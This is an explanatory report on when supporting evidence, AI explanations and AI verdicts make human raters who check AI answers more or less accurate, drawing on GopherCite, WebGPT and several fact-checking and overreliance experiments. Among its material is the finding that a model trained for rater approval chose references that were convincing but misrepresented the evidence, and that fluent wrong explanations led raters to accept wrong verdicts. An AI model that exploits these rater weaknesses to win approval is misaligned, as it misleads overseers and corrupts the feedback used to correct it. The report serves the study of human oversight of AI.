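# When extra evidence makes human raters less accurate

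## What raters judge, what they are shown and how their accuracy is measured

Raters are people who judge whether an AI system's answer, or another claim, is correct. Many are shown supporting material beside the claim, such as passages from a search engine, quotations, an AI's explanation of why the claim is true or false, and sometimes the AI's own conclusion. Designers add this material on the assumption that better-informed raters make fewer mistakes, which is often true. Since 2023, though, several experiments have found kinds of assistance that either lowered accuracy or left it unchanged, while raters took longer, felt more confident or accepted more wrong answers. One possible cause is evidence overload, a fall in accuracy caused by the amount of material. Misplaced reliance on the AI, tiredness and the effort of checking can have similar effects.

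### The rating task

Developers train language models, the systems behind chatbots, partly on human judgments. To train GopherCite, a question-answering model that DeepMind built in 2022, Menick, Trebacz and colleagues showed raters a question and two candidate answers, each with a quotation as support (*Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, 2022). Raters marked whether each answer was plausible and whether the quotation supported it, then chose the answer they preferred. The researchers trained GopherCite to imitate answers with good marks. They used the preferences to train a second model, called a reward model, to predict which of two answers a rater would prefer, and then adjusted GopherCite so that its answers scored well with the reward model. They repeated this process several times. If raters make the same mistake often enough, the reward model learns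 it too, and the next version of the language model is rewarded for repeating it.

Developers also use ratings to measure how often a model gets its facts right, by having people check a sample of its sentences. Outside AI development, fact-checkers make the same kind of judgment when they decide what to publish about a politician's speech or a viral post.

In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) asked 80 crowdworkers to judge claims written to fool people. One claim was that only one spacecraft has visited Neptune and that the planet has more than 13 moons. This claim is awkward to judge because it joins two statements, and a rater should call it true only if both hold. Voyager 2 flew past Neptune in August 1989, and no other craft has been there. Astronomers knew of 14 moons when the study ran, and NASA's *Neptune Moons Facts* now gives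 16, so the claim is true with either count.

*WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) trained an OpenAI model that browsed the web before answering. Its raters judged the narrower question of whether a reliable reference or common knowledge supported each statement in an answer, and they were not required to do their own research. In the full procedure, they read an answer, rated how trustworthy its references were, marked every statement for support and relevance, did the same for a second answer, and then compared the two on several scales. Most of this was optional most of the time. One comparison took about 10 minutes, and two raters agreed 73% of the time. Training used only the last rating, for overall usefulness.

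### What can stand beside the claim

Seven kinds of material recur in these studies. The table shows how each might look beside the Neptune claim. The passage, explanation, verdict and opposing argument come from Si and colleagues' example, and the other entries are illustrations.

| Layer | What it is | Beside the Neptune claim |
|---|---|---|
| Full source | A whole document | An encyclopedia article on Neptune |
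| Retrieved passage | A piece of source text that a search system finds, unaltered | A paragraph on Voyager 2's flyby that names the moons Nereid and Triton |
| Selected quotation | A sentence or two that an AI picks out, word for word | The sentence that gives the number of moons |
| Explanation | AI-written text that argues for or accounts for a verdict | Only Voyager 2 has been there, and Neptune has 14 moons |
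| Verdict | The AI's statement that the claim is true or false | "True" |
| Confidence score | The AI's estimate that its verdict is right | 95% |
| Opposing argument | An AI-written case for the other side | There are proposals for new missions, so more than one craft has visited; 14 moons contradicts "more than 13" |

The opposing argument in that example is wrong on both counts, since a proposal is not a visit and 14 is more than 13. ChatGPT wrote it because the researchers asked it to argue against a true claim.

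Other people wrote the sources, passages and quotations that raters are shown, and software only selects them. The AI itself writes the explanations, verdicts and opposing arguments. Selection can still go wrong. Si and colleagues retrieved the ten most relevant Wikipedia paragraphs for each claim, averaging 188 words each, and for almost one claim in five those paragraphs lacked a sentence that the rater needed. Menick and colleagues built GopherCite so that its quotations had to match the source exactly, which guarantees that the wording is accurate but not that the quotation is fairly chosen.

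In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study, people checked sentences written by the chatbot Gemini. The researchers also ran an AI fact-checker 50 times on each sentence. Its confidence score was the share of runs with properly formatted results that agreed with the most common verdict. The score can be trusted only to the extent that high scores go with correct verdicts, which the researchers found was fairly true of their system.

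Raters are often shown several of these layers at once, which makes the results harder to interpret. In Si and colleagues' study, the explanations contained a verdict but the retrieved passages did not. If raters do worse with explanations than with passages, the cause may be the AI's prose or the verdict stated at the top of it. To separate the two, an experiment has to show or withhold each layer independently.

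### How researchers score a rater

The basic measure is accuracy, the share of a rater's judgments that match a trusted label. Researchers get these labels in different ways. Si and colleagues used claims written from particular Wikipedia sentences. Jain and colleagues had three people trained in fact-checking label each of 1,918 sentences, and took the majority view. In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) had a model extract facts from science articles and confirmed that its answers were right. They then had the model write plausible wrong answers, and mixed the two so that 30% of the answers raters saw were wrong.

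These choices affect what an accuracy figure means. Half of the claims in Si and colleagues' study were true, so guessing would score about 50%, and raters with no help scored 59%. In the Irons experiment, marking every answer as correct would have scored about 70%. Jain and colleagues counted "can't confidently assess" as an error, so declining to guess lowered a rater's accuracy. They also reported accuracy in two forms that are not directly comparable. Individual raters were right 75.1% of the time on the full set, while the majority vote of several raters on each sentence was right 80.6% of the time.

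Time per claim is a second measure, and it varies widely. Raters in the Irons study took between 25 and 46 seconds per answer, depending on what they were shown, though the researchers timed only correct judgments. Raters in Jain and colleagues' main comparison of assistants judged about 14 sentences an hour, or roughly four minutes each.

Most studies also ask raters how confident they are, usually on a scale from 1 to 5. Ideally, confidence is high when a judgment is right and low when it is wrong. Si and colleagues converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1 and found that raters with any kind of assistance averaged above 0.6 even on the claims they got wrong.

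Another measure is the acceptance rate, the share of AI answers that raters mark as correct. If 70% of the answers are right, a careful rater should accept about 70% of them. Matching that rate is weak evidence of accuracy, because someone who accepted 70% of answers at random would also match it but be right only 58% of the time. The acceptance rate is more useful for identifying raters who accept far too many or too few answers.

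### Overreliance and underreliance

Overreliance means accepting wrong AI output more often than the rater would have erred unaided. Underreliance means rejecting or ignoring AI output that is right. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, distinguish these behaviours from trust, which is an attitude, because people may also rely on a system to save time or effort. They trace the two concepts to the 1990s, when automation researchers used the terms misuse and disuse.

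To see either one, a researcher has to measure raters' accuracy separately on the claims the AI got right and the claims it got wrong. Suppose an AI gives the right verdict on 80 of 100 claims. One group of raters works alone, and another sees the AI's verdict and explanation.

| Claims judged correctly | Raters alone | Raters with AI verdict and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| AI right (80 claims) | 56 | 64 |
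| AI wrong (20 claims) | 14 | 6 |
| All 100 claims | 70 | 70 |

The totals in the bottom row match because the assisted group's gain on the 80 claims the AI judged correctly happens to cancel its loss on the 20 it got wrong. With a better or worse AI, the totals would differ. The assisted group accepted 14 of the 20 wrong verdicts, which is overreliance, while raters working alone made only 6 mistakes on those claims. The assisted group also rejected 16 correct verdicts, which is underreliance. They would have scored 80 if they had copied the AI every time.

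Irons and colleagues found that groups of raters with similar accuracy accepted answers at different rates. Accuracy was 85.7% for raters shown the full article, 83.1% for those shown three retrieved paragraphs and 80.8% for those shown an AI explanation, and the differences were not statistically significant. The groups accepted 71.5%, 64.7% and 86.5% of answers, respectively. Since 70% of the answers were correct, the explanation group accepted far too many and the paragraph group slightly too few.

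Comparison with unaided raters is an important part of the definition of overreliance, because the claims an AI gets wrong tend to be hard for people too. On the sentences where Jain and colleagues' assistant was least confident, raters who worked without help and never saw its verdicts judged 71.3% correctly when the assistant was right and 61.5% when it was wrong. Some of the mistakes that assisted raters make when the assistant is wrong are therefore ones they would make without it.

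Many studies count any wrong final answer that follows wrong advice as overreliance, even if the person had already settled on that answer. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, describes this as a traditional approach. Researchers usually address the problem by having people judge first, showing them the advice and letting them revise, so that they can see who changed their mind. Twenty of the 22 experiments did this. But committing to an answer before seeing the AI's can itself reduce overreliance, as Jain and colleagues point out in their survey of earlier work, and raters who see everything at once make no such commitment. Comparing separate groups of people with and without help avoids this effect but doesn't show which individuals the AI swayed.

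### Why more evidence looked like the remedy

The case for showing raters evidence began with the difficulty of judging an arbitrary claim, which may be technical or vague and gives a rater no obvious place to start. Nakano and colleagues argued that judging whether a set of sources supports a claim is much easier than judging whether the claim is true. It is also easier to write an unambiguous procedure for judging support, which should help raters agree more often. Menick and colleagues went further by replacing links to whole pages with exact quotations, so that raters could check the support faster.

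In a fact-checking experiment in the 2026 thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, non-expert participants could open the evidence behind an AI's prediction. They consistently relied on it, whatever kind of explanation they saw and however certain the AI appeared. Some even tried to work out how reliable the sources were, although the researchers had deliberately left out the sources' names.

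But a claim can be supported and still be false. When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted the company's slogan, and raters marked the answer as both plausible and supported. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions, raters judged 59.3% of one GopherCite version's answers plausible and supported, but only 22.2% were truthful and informative. An accurate quotation can also be one-sided. Menick and colleagues give the example of a study that looks convincing to readers who don't know that several later studies failed to replicate it.

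Training can make the one-sidedness worse. Nakano and colleagues trained WebGPT to win raters' approval. They warned that this encouraged the model to choose references that raters would find convincing, even if those references misrepresented the evidence as a whole. They saw early signs of this in the model's tendency to accept the assumptions in questions.

Both teams suggested a similar solution, a form of debate in which one AI looks for evidence for a claim and another looks for evidence against it. The reasoning seems sound as far as it goes, since a rater cannot discount a cherry-picked study without hearing about the failed replications. Similar reasoning supports showing the text around a quotation, or a note on how reliable its source is. But all of this gives more work to the rater, who in WebGPT's case was already spending ten minutes on each comparison. The additions help only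 if the rater reads them and can tell which of two conflicting quotations deserves more weight.

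## What evidence overload is

A rater with unlimited time and perfect judgment would lose nothing by receiving ten more quotations, since they could read each one and weigh it correctly. The statistician I. J. Good proved a general version of this in "On the Principle of Total Evidence" (1967). If real raters sometimes do worse with more material, at least one condition of Good's proof must fail for them. It matters which one, because a rater who runs out of time needs different help from one who reads everything and misjudges it.

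### Good's theorem

Good was replying to the philosopher A. J. Ayer, who had criticised the view that probability is a logical relation between statements. Ayer imagined someone betting on a horse called Eclipse. The bettor knows that the champion jockey will ride Eclipse, along with many other facts about the race. On the logical view, Eclipse has one probability of winning relative to the fact about the jockey and another relative to all the facts, and both are correct. Yet everyone would rather bet using the probability that takes in more facts, and Ayer asked what could justify this preference. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) shows that others reached versions of Good's answer before him. Frank Ramsey proved a similar result in a note he never published, and Janina Hosiasson, a Polish logician, published two closely related arguments in 1931.

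Good compared deciding now with making a free observation and then deciding. Suppose a rater has to mark a claim true or false, thinks the two equally likely, and can look at one passage first. The passage will favour the claim 80% of the time if the claim is true and 20% of the time if it is false, so a favourable passage supports the claim by 4 to 1. A rater who marks the claim without looking is right half the time, and one who looks and follows the passage is right 80% of the time.

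Now suppose the rater starts out 90% sure that the claim is true. A favourable passage raises this to 97%, and an unfavourable one lowers it to 69%. "True" is the better mark in both cases, so the rater will be right 90% of the time with or without the passage. Good proved that, for a person who reasons perfectly, a free observation either raises accuracy on average or leaves it unchanged.

The proof depends on a fact about averages. A rater who decides now has to settle on one mark and keep it whatever the passage would have shown. The best they can do is choose the mark with the higher average success over all the passages that might have turned up. A rater who looks first can choose the better mark separately for each possible passage. In symbols, let P(k) be the probability of seeing passage k, and let a(m, k) be the chance that mark m is right once the rater has seen it. Then:

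max over m of [ Σ P(k) × a(m, k) ] ≤ Σ P(k) × [ max over m of a(m, k) ]

The left side is the success rate from deciding now, and the right side is the success rate from reading the passage first. They are equal only if the same mark is best for every passage that could turn up.

The guarantee holds only on average, so evidence can still mislead a perfect reasoner about a particular claim. In the example, one false claim in five comes with a favourable passage, and a perfect reasoner will mark those claims true. Reading the passages still makes the reasoner more accurate over many claims.

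Three of Good's premises matter for raters. The observation has to be free, and the reasoner has to update correctly and know how the evidence was selected.

Good's theorem concerned gathering new evidence, while Ayer had asked why people should use all the evidence they already have. Good answered that consulting existing evidence is also an observation, and worth making as long as it takes negligible time and effort. A rater with ten passages on the screen already has the evidence but must still read it, and the effort is far from negligible for someone who spends less than a minute on each answer, as raters typically did in Irons and colleagues' study.

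Correct updating means revising a probability exactly as much as the evidence warrants, then choosing the option that looks best. A rater who counts an irrelevant passage as evidence against the claim is not updating correctly, even with unlimited time to read.

The premise about selection is easier to overlook. In *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, Schwarz points out that people who learn a fact also learn that they know it, and that the calculation has to include this. In one of his examples, a reader choosing between a crime novel and a biography can find out beforehand who the villain is. Finding out takes no effort, but it spoils the novel, so the reader ends up with the biography, which they wanted less. Raters don't face that problem, since reading about Neptune doesn't change how many moons it has. But a rater who sees a supporting quotation also learns that a person or program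 picked it. If the picker would have found a supporting quotation whether or not the claim was true, seeing one is no evidence. Raters who take it at face value can then become less accurate, and the danger is greatest when the picker has an interest in the verdict.

### The definition, and four cases to test it

Researchers in other fields have defined overload in several ways. *A Framework for Information Overload Research in Organizations* (Eppler and Mengis, 2003) reviews 97 articles from management, accounting, marketing and information systems. Many of these describe an inverted U, in which decisions improve with more information up to some point and then get worse. Others define overload as having more to process than a person can handle in the time available. A third group treats feelings of stress or confusion as the sign of overload.

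In this report, a set of material overloads a rater if the rater would have judged more accurately after seeing only part of it for the same length of time, and if the loss of accuracy comes from the quantity of the remaining material rather than its content. The definition is based on accuracy because how swamped a rater feels may not match how well they judge. A rater with more material than they can read may also skim it skilfully and lose no accuracy.

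The part of the evidence used for comparison must be one that a designer could pick without knowing whether the claim is true, such as the search engine's top result or the passages that address the point at issue. Otherwise almost any set of evidence would qualify as overload, because a designer who knew that a claim was true could raise accuracy by deleting all the evidence against it.

An experimenter can test whether the quantity or the content of the extra material lowers accuracy by replacing it with neutral material of the same length on the same subject. Material is neutral if it is as likely to turn up when the claim is true as when it is false. If accuracy stays low after the swap, the quantity caused the drop, and if accuracy recovers, the content did. The subject has to match because a rater checking how many moons Neptune has can dismiss a cake recipe at a glance, but has to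 read a paragraph about Neptune's rings to find out that it doesn't give the number.

Suppose a rater has ten relevant-looking passages and one minute to read them. Ten paragraphs as long as those in Si and colleagues' study would take most adults about eight minutes. One passage supports or undermines the claim by 4 to 1, the other nine are neutral, and the rater has time to read only one, chosen more or less at random. They will find the useful passage one time in ten and be right 80% of the time when they do. Otherwise they will be guessing, so their overall accuracy is 53%. If the search engine's top result is the useful passage half the time, a rater who saw only that result would score 65%. This is overload, because the rater would do just as badly if the other passages were replaced with neutral filler. It happens because reading takes time and the rater doesn't know where to look.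 If the passages were ranked and the rater read only the top one, the other nine would do no harm.

A single persuasive but false explanation is a different case, because the raters' mistake is overreliance. For example, raters might read a fluent 60-word argument that Neptune has only 12 moons. They may well do worse with it than with nothing, which satisfies the comparison because "nothing" is one of the parts a designer could show. But 60 neutral words would do no harm, so the harm comes from the content.

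Two misleading passages are not overload either. Both may be genuine, like the unreplicated study in Menick and colleagues' example, and the rater may have ample time to read them. If each supports a false claim by 4 to 1 and they are independent, a perfect reasoner who started at even odds would end up 94% sure of the claim. Replacing them with neutral passages would remove the error, but so would adding a third passage that reports the failed replications. A misled rater needs more evidence, whereas an overloaded rater needs less evidence or a better arrangement of it. A designer who treated every drop in accuracy as overload would cut material in both cases, which would leave the misled rater guessing.

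Finally, suppose there are a hundred passages with a perfect index, which takes the rater straight to the sentence that settles the claim. *Coping with Information Load*, a 1986 review for librarians by Rudd and Rudd, distinguishes the supply of information from the load, the amount a person actually takes in. Here the supply is the largest of the four cases, but the load is one sentence. Accuracy doesn't fall, so there is no overload. The rater has to trust the index, though, because one who suspects it missed something will start reading the other 99 passages.

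### Dilution

Too much evidence can make raters less accurate even when they have time to read it all, because they may weigh it badly. In 1981 the psychologists Richard Nisbett, Henry Zukier and Richard Lemley described a dilution effect, in which useless facts about a person weakened the influence of a useful one on people's predictions of how that person would behave. Psychologists call the useful facts diagnostic, meaning that they are more or less probable if a hypothesis is true than if it is false.

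An example with ten passages shows how large the effect could be. The rater starts with even odds on the claim and has plenty of time. One passage favours the claim by 4 to 1 and the other nine are neutral. The rater should multiply the odds by the weight of each passage. Multiplying by 4 once and by 1 nine times gives odds of 4 to 1, or 80%, so the neutral passages make no difference. If the rater instead judges each passage separately, giving 80% for the useful one and 50% for each of the others, and then averages the ten judgements, the result is (80 + 9 × 50) ÷ 10, or 53%.

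In 1975, James Shanteau found that uninformative evidence could make people's probability estimates less accurate. An experimenter drew coloured beads from one of two boxes, putting each bead back after drawing it. One box was 70% white and 30% red, and the other was the reverse. After two white beads, participants put the probability that the beads came from the mostly white box at 69.3% on average, when the right answer was 84%. The experimenter then drew one white and one red bead, and the average fell to 64.0%. After another white and another red, it fell to 60.6%. A white bead and a red bead cancel out exactly, so the right answer was still 84%.

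Dilution does not always make raters less accurate. At 53% the claim still looks more likely to be true than false, and a rater who has to pick one will mark it true, as the perfect reasoner would. Dilution can reduce accuracy when the outcome depends on how strong the belief is. A rater at 80% would probably commit to a verdict, while one at 53% might decline to guess, and Jain and colleagues scored declining as an error.

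Prior expectations can also turn dilution into wrong answers. Suppose the rater knows that only one claim in three is true. A passage that favours the claim by 4 to 1 should raise its probability from 33% to 67%, and the rater should mark it true. If nine neutral passages dilute the overall impression to 53%, the probability rises only to 36%, and the rater marks it false. This rater will mark every such claim false, whatever the useful passage contains, and be right 67% of the time. A rater who saw only the useful passage would follow it and be right 80% of the time. This is overload by the definition above, and it happens without a time limit.

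Psychologists disagree about whether people really average the evidence they see. Another explanation is that people mention things in ordinary conversation because they matter, so someone who receives an apparently irrelevant fact may assume it was meant to count. *The conversational basis for the dilution effect* attributes the dilution effect partly to this habit, based on an experiment in which people judged a product from useful information with and without useless additions. Raters who see ten passages beside a claim may likewise suppose that someone chose all ten for a reason.

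Peters and Rothbart, in *Typicality Can Create, Eliminate, and Reverse the Dilution Effect*, offer another explanation of dilution in judgments about people. They argue that the extra details in the 1981 experiments made the person seem less typical of the group on which the prediction rested. Typical details could remove the effect or even reverse it. *Inference, Not Dilution in the Dilution Effect* reports an experiment with simple visual stimuli in which dilution came from what people inferred about features they had not seen, not from a faulty way of combining the evidence.

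This last possibility matters for retrieved passages, because a passage that doesn't mention the claim is not always neutral. Suppose a search would turn up a second supporting passage 60% of the time if the claim were true and 30% of the time if it were false. Then failing to find one is evidence against the claim, by 7 to 4, and the perfect reasoner's confidence should drop from 80% to 70%. A rater who becomes less sure after nine unhelpful passages may be reasoning well about how the search works. To show that dilution is a mistake, an experimenter has to ensure that the extra items are neutral and that participants know how they were chosen. Shanteau's work with beads met these conditions fairly well.

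### The 1974 dispute over shoppers

Consumer researchers were the first to fight at length over whether people really choose worse with more information. In 1974 Jacob Jacoby, Donald Speller and Carol Kohn published an experiment in which people chose among brands of laundry detergent. The researchers varied both the number of brands and the number of facts about each. To score the choices, they compared the brand that each person picked with the one that best matched the preferences the person had stated. They treated the total number of facts as the information load, and reported that people chose less well when the load was high. Jacoby, Speller and Berning (1974), in *Brand Choice Behavior as a Function of Information Load*, repeated the test with 192 housewives and reported results that tended to confirm a limit on how much information consumers can use. (Berning was Kohn's married name.)

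J. Edward Russo reanalysed the first experiment in the same year, under the title "More Information Is Better". His main objection was that adding brands is different from adding facts about each brand. Adding brands makes a guess less likely to be right, so accuracy falls even if shoppers' ability to handle information doesn't change. For example, shoppers who recognise their best brand half the time and otherwise guess will pick it 62.5% of the time with 4 brands and 54.2% with 12. When Russo separated the two effects, extra facts about each brand were associated with better choices.

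Later researchers disagreed. Eppler and Mengis list Russo among the critics but regard the inverted U as finally confirmed. Rudd and Rudd concluded from the same literature that reanalyses and newer studies had generally shown consumers choosing better with more information. A 1982 article, summarised in UCLA Anderson Review's *Did You Forget, or Never Know?*, found harm when shoppers had more than 10 products or at least 15 attributes to consider. Grether and Wilde (1984), in *Consumer Choice and Information*, found that people screened out irrelevant facts quite well, and that the quality of their choices depended on how many attributes were salient to them. They saw only weak signs of overload, when many attributes were salient and people had information on all of them.

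The statistical problems continued. In 1987, Kevin Keller and Richard Staelin separated the quantity of information from its quality and reported overload. In *Information Overload and the Nonrobustness of Linear Models*, van Rossen and Johnson replied that the method could have produced similar results even if consumers had unlimited ability to process information. "Finally confirmed" therefore seems too strong a description of the consumer studies.

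The related claim that too many options put people off choosing had a similar history. In a well-known experiment, 30% of shoppers who saw 6 jams on a tasting table bought one, compared with 3% of those who saw 24. *Can There Ever Be Too Many Options?* (Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd, 2010) combined 50 experiments with 5,036 participants and found an average effect of virtually zero, with wide variation between studies. These experiments mostly measured whether people chose at all and how satisfied they were, so they are only indirect evidence about accuracy.

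Time pressure may explain part of the disagreement. Rudd and Rudd note that neither the consumer studies nor a line of research on clinical psychologists' diagnoses set an explicit time limit. Most of the diagnosis studies found that accuracy rose or stayed level with more information, and only one reported overload. In early laboratory experiments that fixed the rate at which information arrived, people's output generally rose with the rate and then fell when it became very high, though group decisions under time pressure gave mixed results. Rudd and Rudd also object that such experiments often prevented people from skipping information, which is how they normally avoid overload. Raters fall between these two conditions because they can usually skip material but may have a quota or be paid a fixed sum per task. They also often cannot tell which passage to skip until they have read it.

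Judging one claim true or false avoids the problem Russo identified, because the rater has two options however many passages they see. The problem returns if an experimenter adds candidate answers along with evidence. Guessing is right less often with four answers than with two, so a drop in accuracy would not by itself show that raters had too much to read.

### Confidence rises even when accuracy does not

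Several experiments suggest that people don't notice when extra material has stopped helping. In 1965 the psychologist Stuart Oskamp gave 32 judges, including practising clinical psychologists and students, a description of a real patient in four instalments. After each instalment, the judges answered the same 25 multiple-choice questions about the patient's behaviour and attitudes. With five options per question, guessing would score 20%. The judges scored 26.0%, 23.0%, 28.4% and 27.8% at the four stages, while their average estimate of their own accuracy rose from 33.2% to 52.8%.

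Paul Slovic found much the same among eight experienced horse-race handicappers in 1973. They predicted the results of past races from data that did not identify the horses. Each handicapper chose which facts to see, starting with the 5 they considered most useful and going up to 40. They picked the winner about 17% of the time with 5 facts and did no better with 40. Their confidence was about 19% at first, close to their accuracy, but rose above 30% as they added facts they had considered less useful.

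In *Effects of amount of information on judgment accuracy and confidence* (2008), Tsai, Klayman and Hastie report that across three studies, confidence rose more than accuracy as people received more information. In one of the studies, described in The Health Care Blog's *More information makes you more confident if not more accurate* (2011), experts in college football predicted the outcomes of games. The overall result is milder than Oskamp's because it allows for some improvement in accuracy. The researchers suggest that people fail to adjust for the mental limits that keep them from using extra information well. Good's theorem helps show why that would produce overconfidence. More relevant evidence usually does improve a perfect reasoner's judgments, so it makes sense for such a reasoner to feel surer. People seem to grow more confident as if they had used the evidence perfectly.

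None of this is overload by the definition above, because accuracy did not fall. The extra facts wasted time and made confidence a worse guide to which judgments were right. *The illusion of knowledge* (2007) reports an actual loss. In an experiment with real bets, sports fans who knew the teams' names earned less money than fans who didn't, yet continued to believe that the names helped them. This is probably not overload either, since a team's name is short and easy to read. The fans more likely gave the names too much weight, and a neutral fact of the same length would presumably not have reduced their earnings.

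Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) extended this line of research to AI assistance in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*. Their 27 participants, all master's students from technical fields, solved up to 16 visual puzzles in which they inferred a missing panel from a pattern, and they earned money for each correct answer. They first answered alone, then saw the AI's answer and could change their own, and then saw an explanation and could change it again. The explanation was either a written argument from a language model or a heat map of the parts of the image that had most influenced a vision model. Participants knew that the AI had been right about 76% of the time in the past.

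| Stage | Accuracy | Confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After the AI's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

Seeing the AI's answer raised accuracy by almost 13 points and left confidence unchanged. Adding the explanation raised confidence by a statistically significant but small amount, a fifth of a point on a five-point scale (p = 0.01). Accuracy fell by one point, which is well within chance (p = 0.96) and so is not evidence of overload. Some of the added confidence may have come from having another chance to think, because the explanation always came last and no group got a third look at the puzzle without one. In two further experiments by the same team, the value of an explanation depended on the kind of problem.

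Cohen and colleagues also separated the puzzles the AI got right from those it got wrong. An explanation might have helped expose the AI's mistakes even with no gain overall. When the AI was wrong, participants answered 33.7% of puzzles correctly both before and after the explanation. When it was right, their accuracy went from 64.8% to 62.0%, which was not a significant difference. The researchers warn that a sample of 27 could easily miss a modest effect in either direction.

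## Overreliance on explanations and verdicts

An explanation can make raters less accurate even if it takes only a few seconds to read. Cohen and colleagues saw no such loss on visual puzzles, but Si and colleagues found one in a fact-checking experiment, on the claims where the AI was wrong. Si and colleagues generated the explanations with GPT-3.5 in July and August 2023, so their figures come from a system several generations old. The design is still useful because separate groups judged claims with passages, with an explanation, with both and with neither.

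### Sixty words beside ten passages

The researchers drew 200 claims from FoolMeTwice, a collection that crowdworkers wrote from Wikipedia pages. Checking any of the claims took at least two sentences of Wikipedia. Each participant judged 20 claims, ten true and ten false, and the instructions discouraged them from searching the web. Sixteen people went into each of five groups, which makes 1,600 judgments (the paper prints 1,500). The groups saw:

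- the claim alone
- the claim and ten retrieved passages
- the claim and a ChatGPT explanation that opened with a verdict
- the claim and a contrastive explanation, meaning one ChatGPT argument that the claim was true beside another that it was false
- the claim, the ten passages and the one-sided explanation, with citations linking the explanation to the passages

ChatGPT wrote its explanations from the same ten passages. Its verdicts were right on 78% of the claims, compared with 59.5% without the passages. Its explanation of the Neptune claim was about 60 words long, while a set of ten passages averaged nearly 1,900. The interface opened only the top passage, and raters had to click to read the others.

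Raters who saw only the claim were right 59% of the time. Those who also saw passages were right 73% of the time and those who saw an explanation 74%, which is not a statistically significant difference (p = 0.32). Raters took 1.0 minute per claim with the explanation and 2.5 minutes with the passages.

The researchers then sorted the claims by whether the verdict in ChatGPT's one-sided explanation was correct. They compared all five groups on both sets of claims, including the groups that never saw that explanation.

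| What raters saw | Accuracy where the explanation was right | Accuracy where it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claim alone | 61% | 49% |
| Ten passages | 79% | 54% |
| Explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Contrastive explanation | 73% | 56% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |

Raters who read a wrong explanation did worse than chance, and significantly worse than raters who had no help. This drop in accuracy reflects overreliance rather than evidence overload.

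The group that saw both passages and an explanation matters most to a designer who wants to add explanations to an interface that already shows passages. These raters took 2.7 minutes per claim, so they apparently did read passages, and most said they had based their judgments on them. Yet they agreed with ChatGPT on 87% of the claims it got right, against 79% for the group that saw only passages, and on 57% of the claims it got wrong, against 46%. The increases of 8 and 11 points are similar, so the explanation seems to have made raters agree more often in general without helping them see which verdicts were right.

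### Why raters followed wrong explanations

Si and colleagues asked raters how they had made each judgment. Those who accepted a wrong explanation mostly wrote that it looked convincing, especially when it quoted the passages, or that they knew nothing about the topic and so trusted ChatGPT. They spent about as long on claims with wrong explanations as on claims with right ones, so nothing in the wrong explanations seems to have made them hesitate.

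Raters who caught a wrong explanation often noticed that it contradicted itself, which accounted for 40.7% of these cases in the explanation group. For example, ChatGPT rejected the true claim that the American judge Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York, but then wrote that he died in Osterville, Massachusetts, and was buried in the Bronx. One rater noticed that the explanation seemed to agree with the claim. In the group shown both explanations and passages, raters who caught a mistake relied on the passages in 63.5% of cases and on a contradiction in 15.9%.

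The passages were a weaker check than this suggests, because ChatGPT had worked from them too. Its verdict was right 80.4% of the time when the ten passages contained every sentence needed to settle the claim, and 67.6% of the time when at least one was missing. So its explanation was more likely to be wrong on the claims where the passages were least useful for catching the error.

Some raters also rejected correct explanations. In the explanation group, they most often relied on personal knowledge or a guess (46.4% of these errors). One rater who had toured Alcatraz accepted a false claim about the prison's music room because they thought they remembered it was true. Raters who had both passages and explanations more often misread the passages (38.1%) or found too little in them (28.6%). For the false claim that the Bee Gees went on tour eleven times, ChatGPT listed nine tours and concluded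 that the evidence did not support eleven. A rater who saw only a couple of tours in the passages still marked the claim true.

If ignorance of the topic explains much of the deference, experts should defer less. *The Role of Explainability in Collaborative Human-AI Disinformation Detection* (Schmitt, Villa-Arenas and colleagues, 2024) found roughly this with 406 crowdworkers and 27 journalists, who rated eight news items with help from a simulated AI that was badly wrong on two of them. Both groups agreed with the AI less on those two items, and the journalists agreed much less than the crowdworkers. Across all eight items, help from the AI raised crowdworkers' accuracy from 73% to 82%, while journalists went from 88% to 89%. Written explanations, taken from human fact-checkers, helped the crowdworkers most. With only eight to ten journalists per version, the experiment could not have detected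 a modest effect on them.

Arguments can still sway people who know the subject. *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025) collected 3,000 human ratings of how plausible answers to everyday commonsense questions were. AI-written arguments for or against an answer shifted the ratings, although people could have settled these questions from their own experience.

A high rate of correct verdicts doesn't guarantee a benefit either. DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, showed people political headlines with fact checks from a language model. The model identified 90% of the false headlines, yet its fact checks did not significantly improve people's ability to tell true headlines from false ones, while fact checks written by humans did. The model's fact checks lowered belief in true headlines that they labelled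 false, and raised belief in false headlines that they labelled uncertain.

### The break-even AI accuracy

Whether a layer helps on average depends on how often the AI is right. Let p be the share of its verdicts that are correct (unrelated to the p of a significance test). Then:

average accuracy = p × (accuracy when the AI is right) + (1 − p) × (accuracy when the AI is wrong)

This gives 0.78 × 87 + 0.22 × 35, or about 76%, for Si and colleagues' explanation group. Their measured accuracy was 74%, and a small gap is expected because each rater saw a random draw of claims. The same calculation gives about 77% for the group with both layers and 69% for the contrastive group.

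Now suppose that adding a layer raises accuracy by some gain on the claims the AI gets right and lowers it by some loss on the claims it gets wrong. Average accuracy changes by p × gain − (1 − p) × loss. Setting this to zero and solving for p gives the break-even AI accuracy:

break-even = loss / (gain + loss)

Showing raters an AI explanation raises their average accuracy if the AI is right more often than the break-even rate. Adding the explanation to the passages raised accuracy by 8 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 11 when the AI was wrong, so the break-even rate is 11/19, or about 58%. Replacing the passages with the explanation also gained 8 points but lost 19, so the rate is 19/27, or about 70%. Compared with showing raters nothing, the explanation gained 26 points and lost 14, so the rate is 14/40, or 35%.

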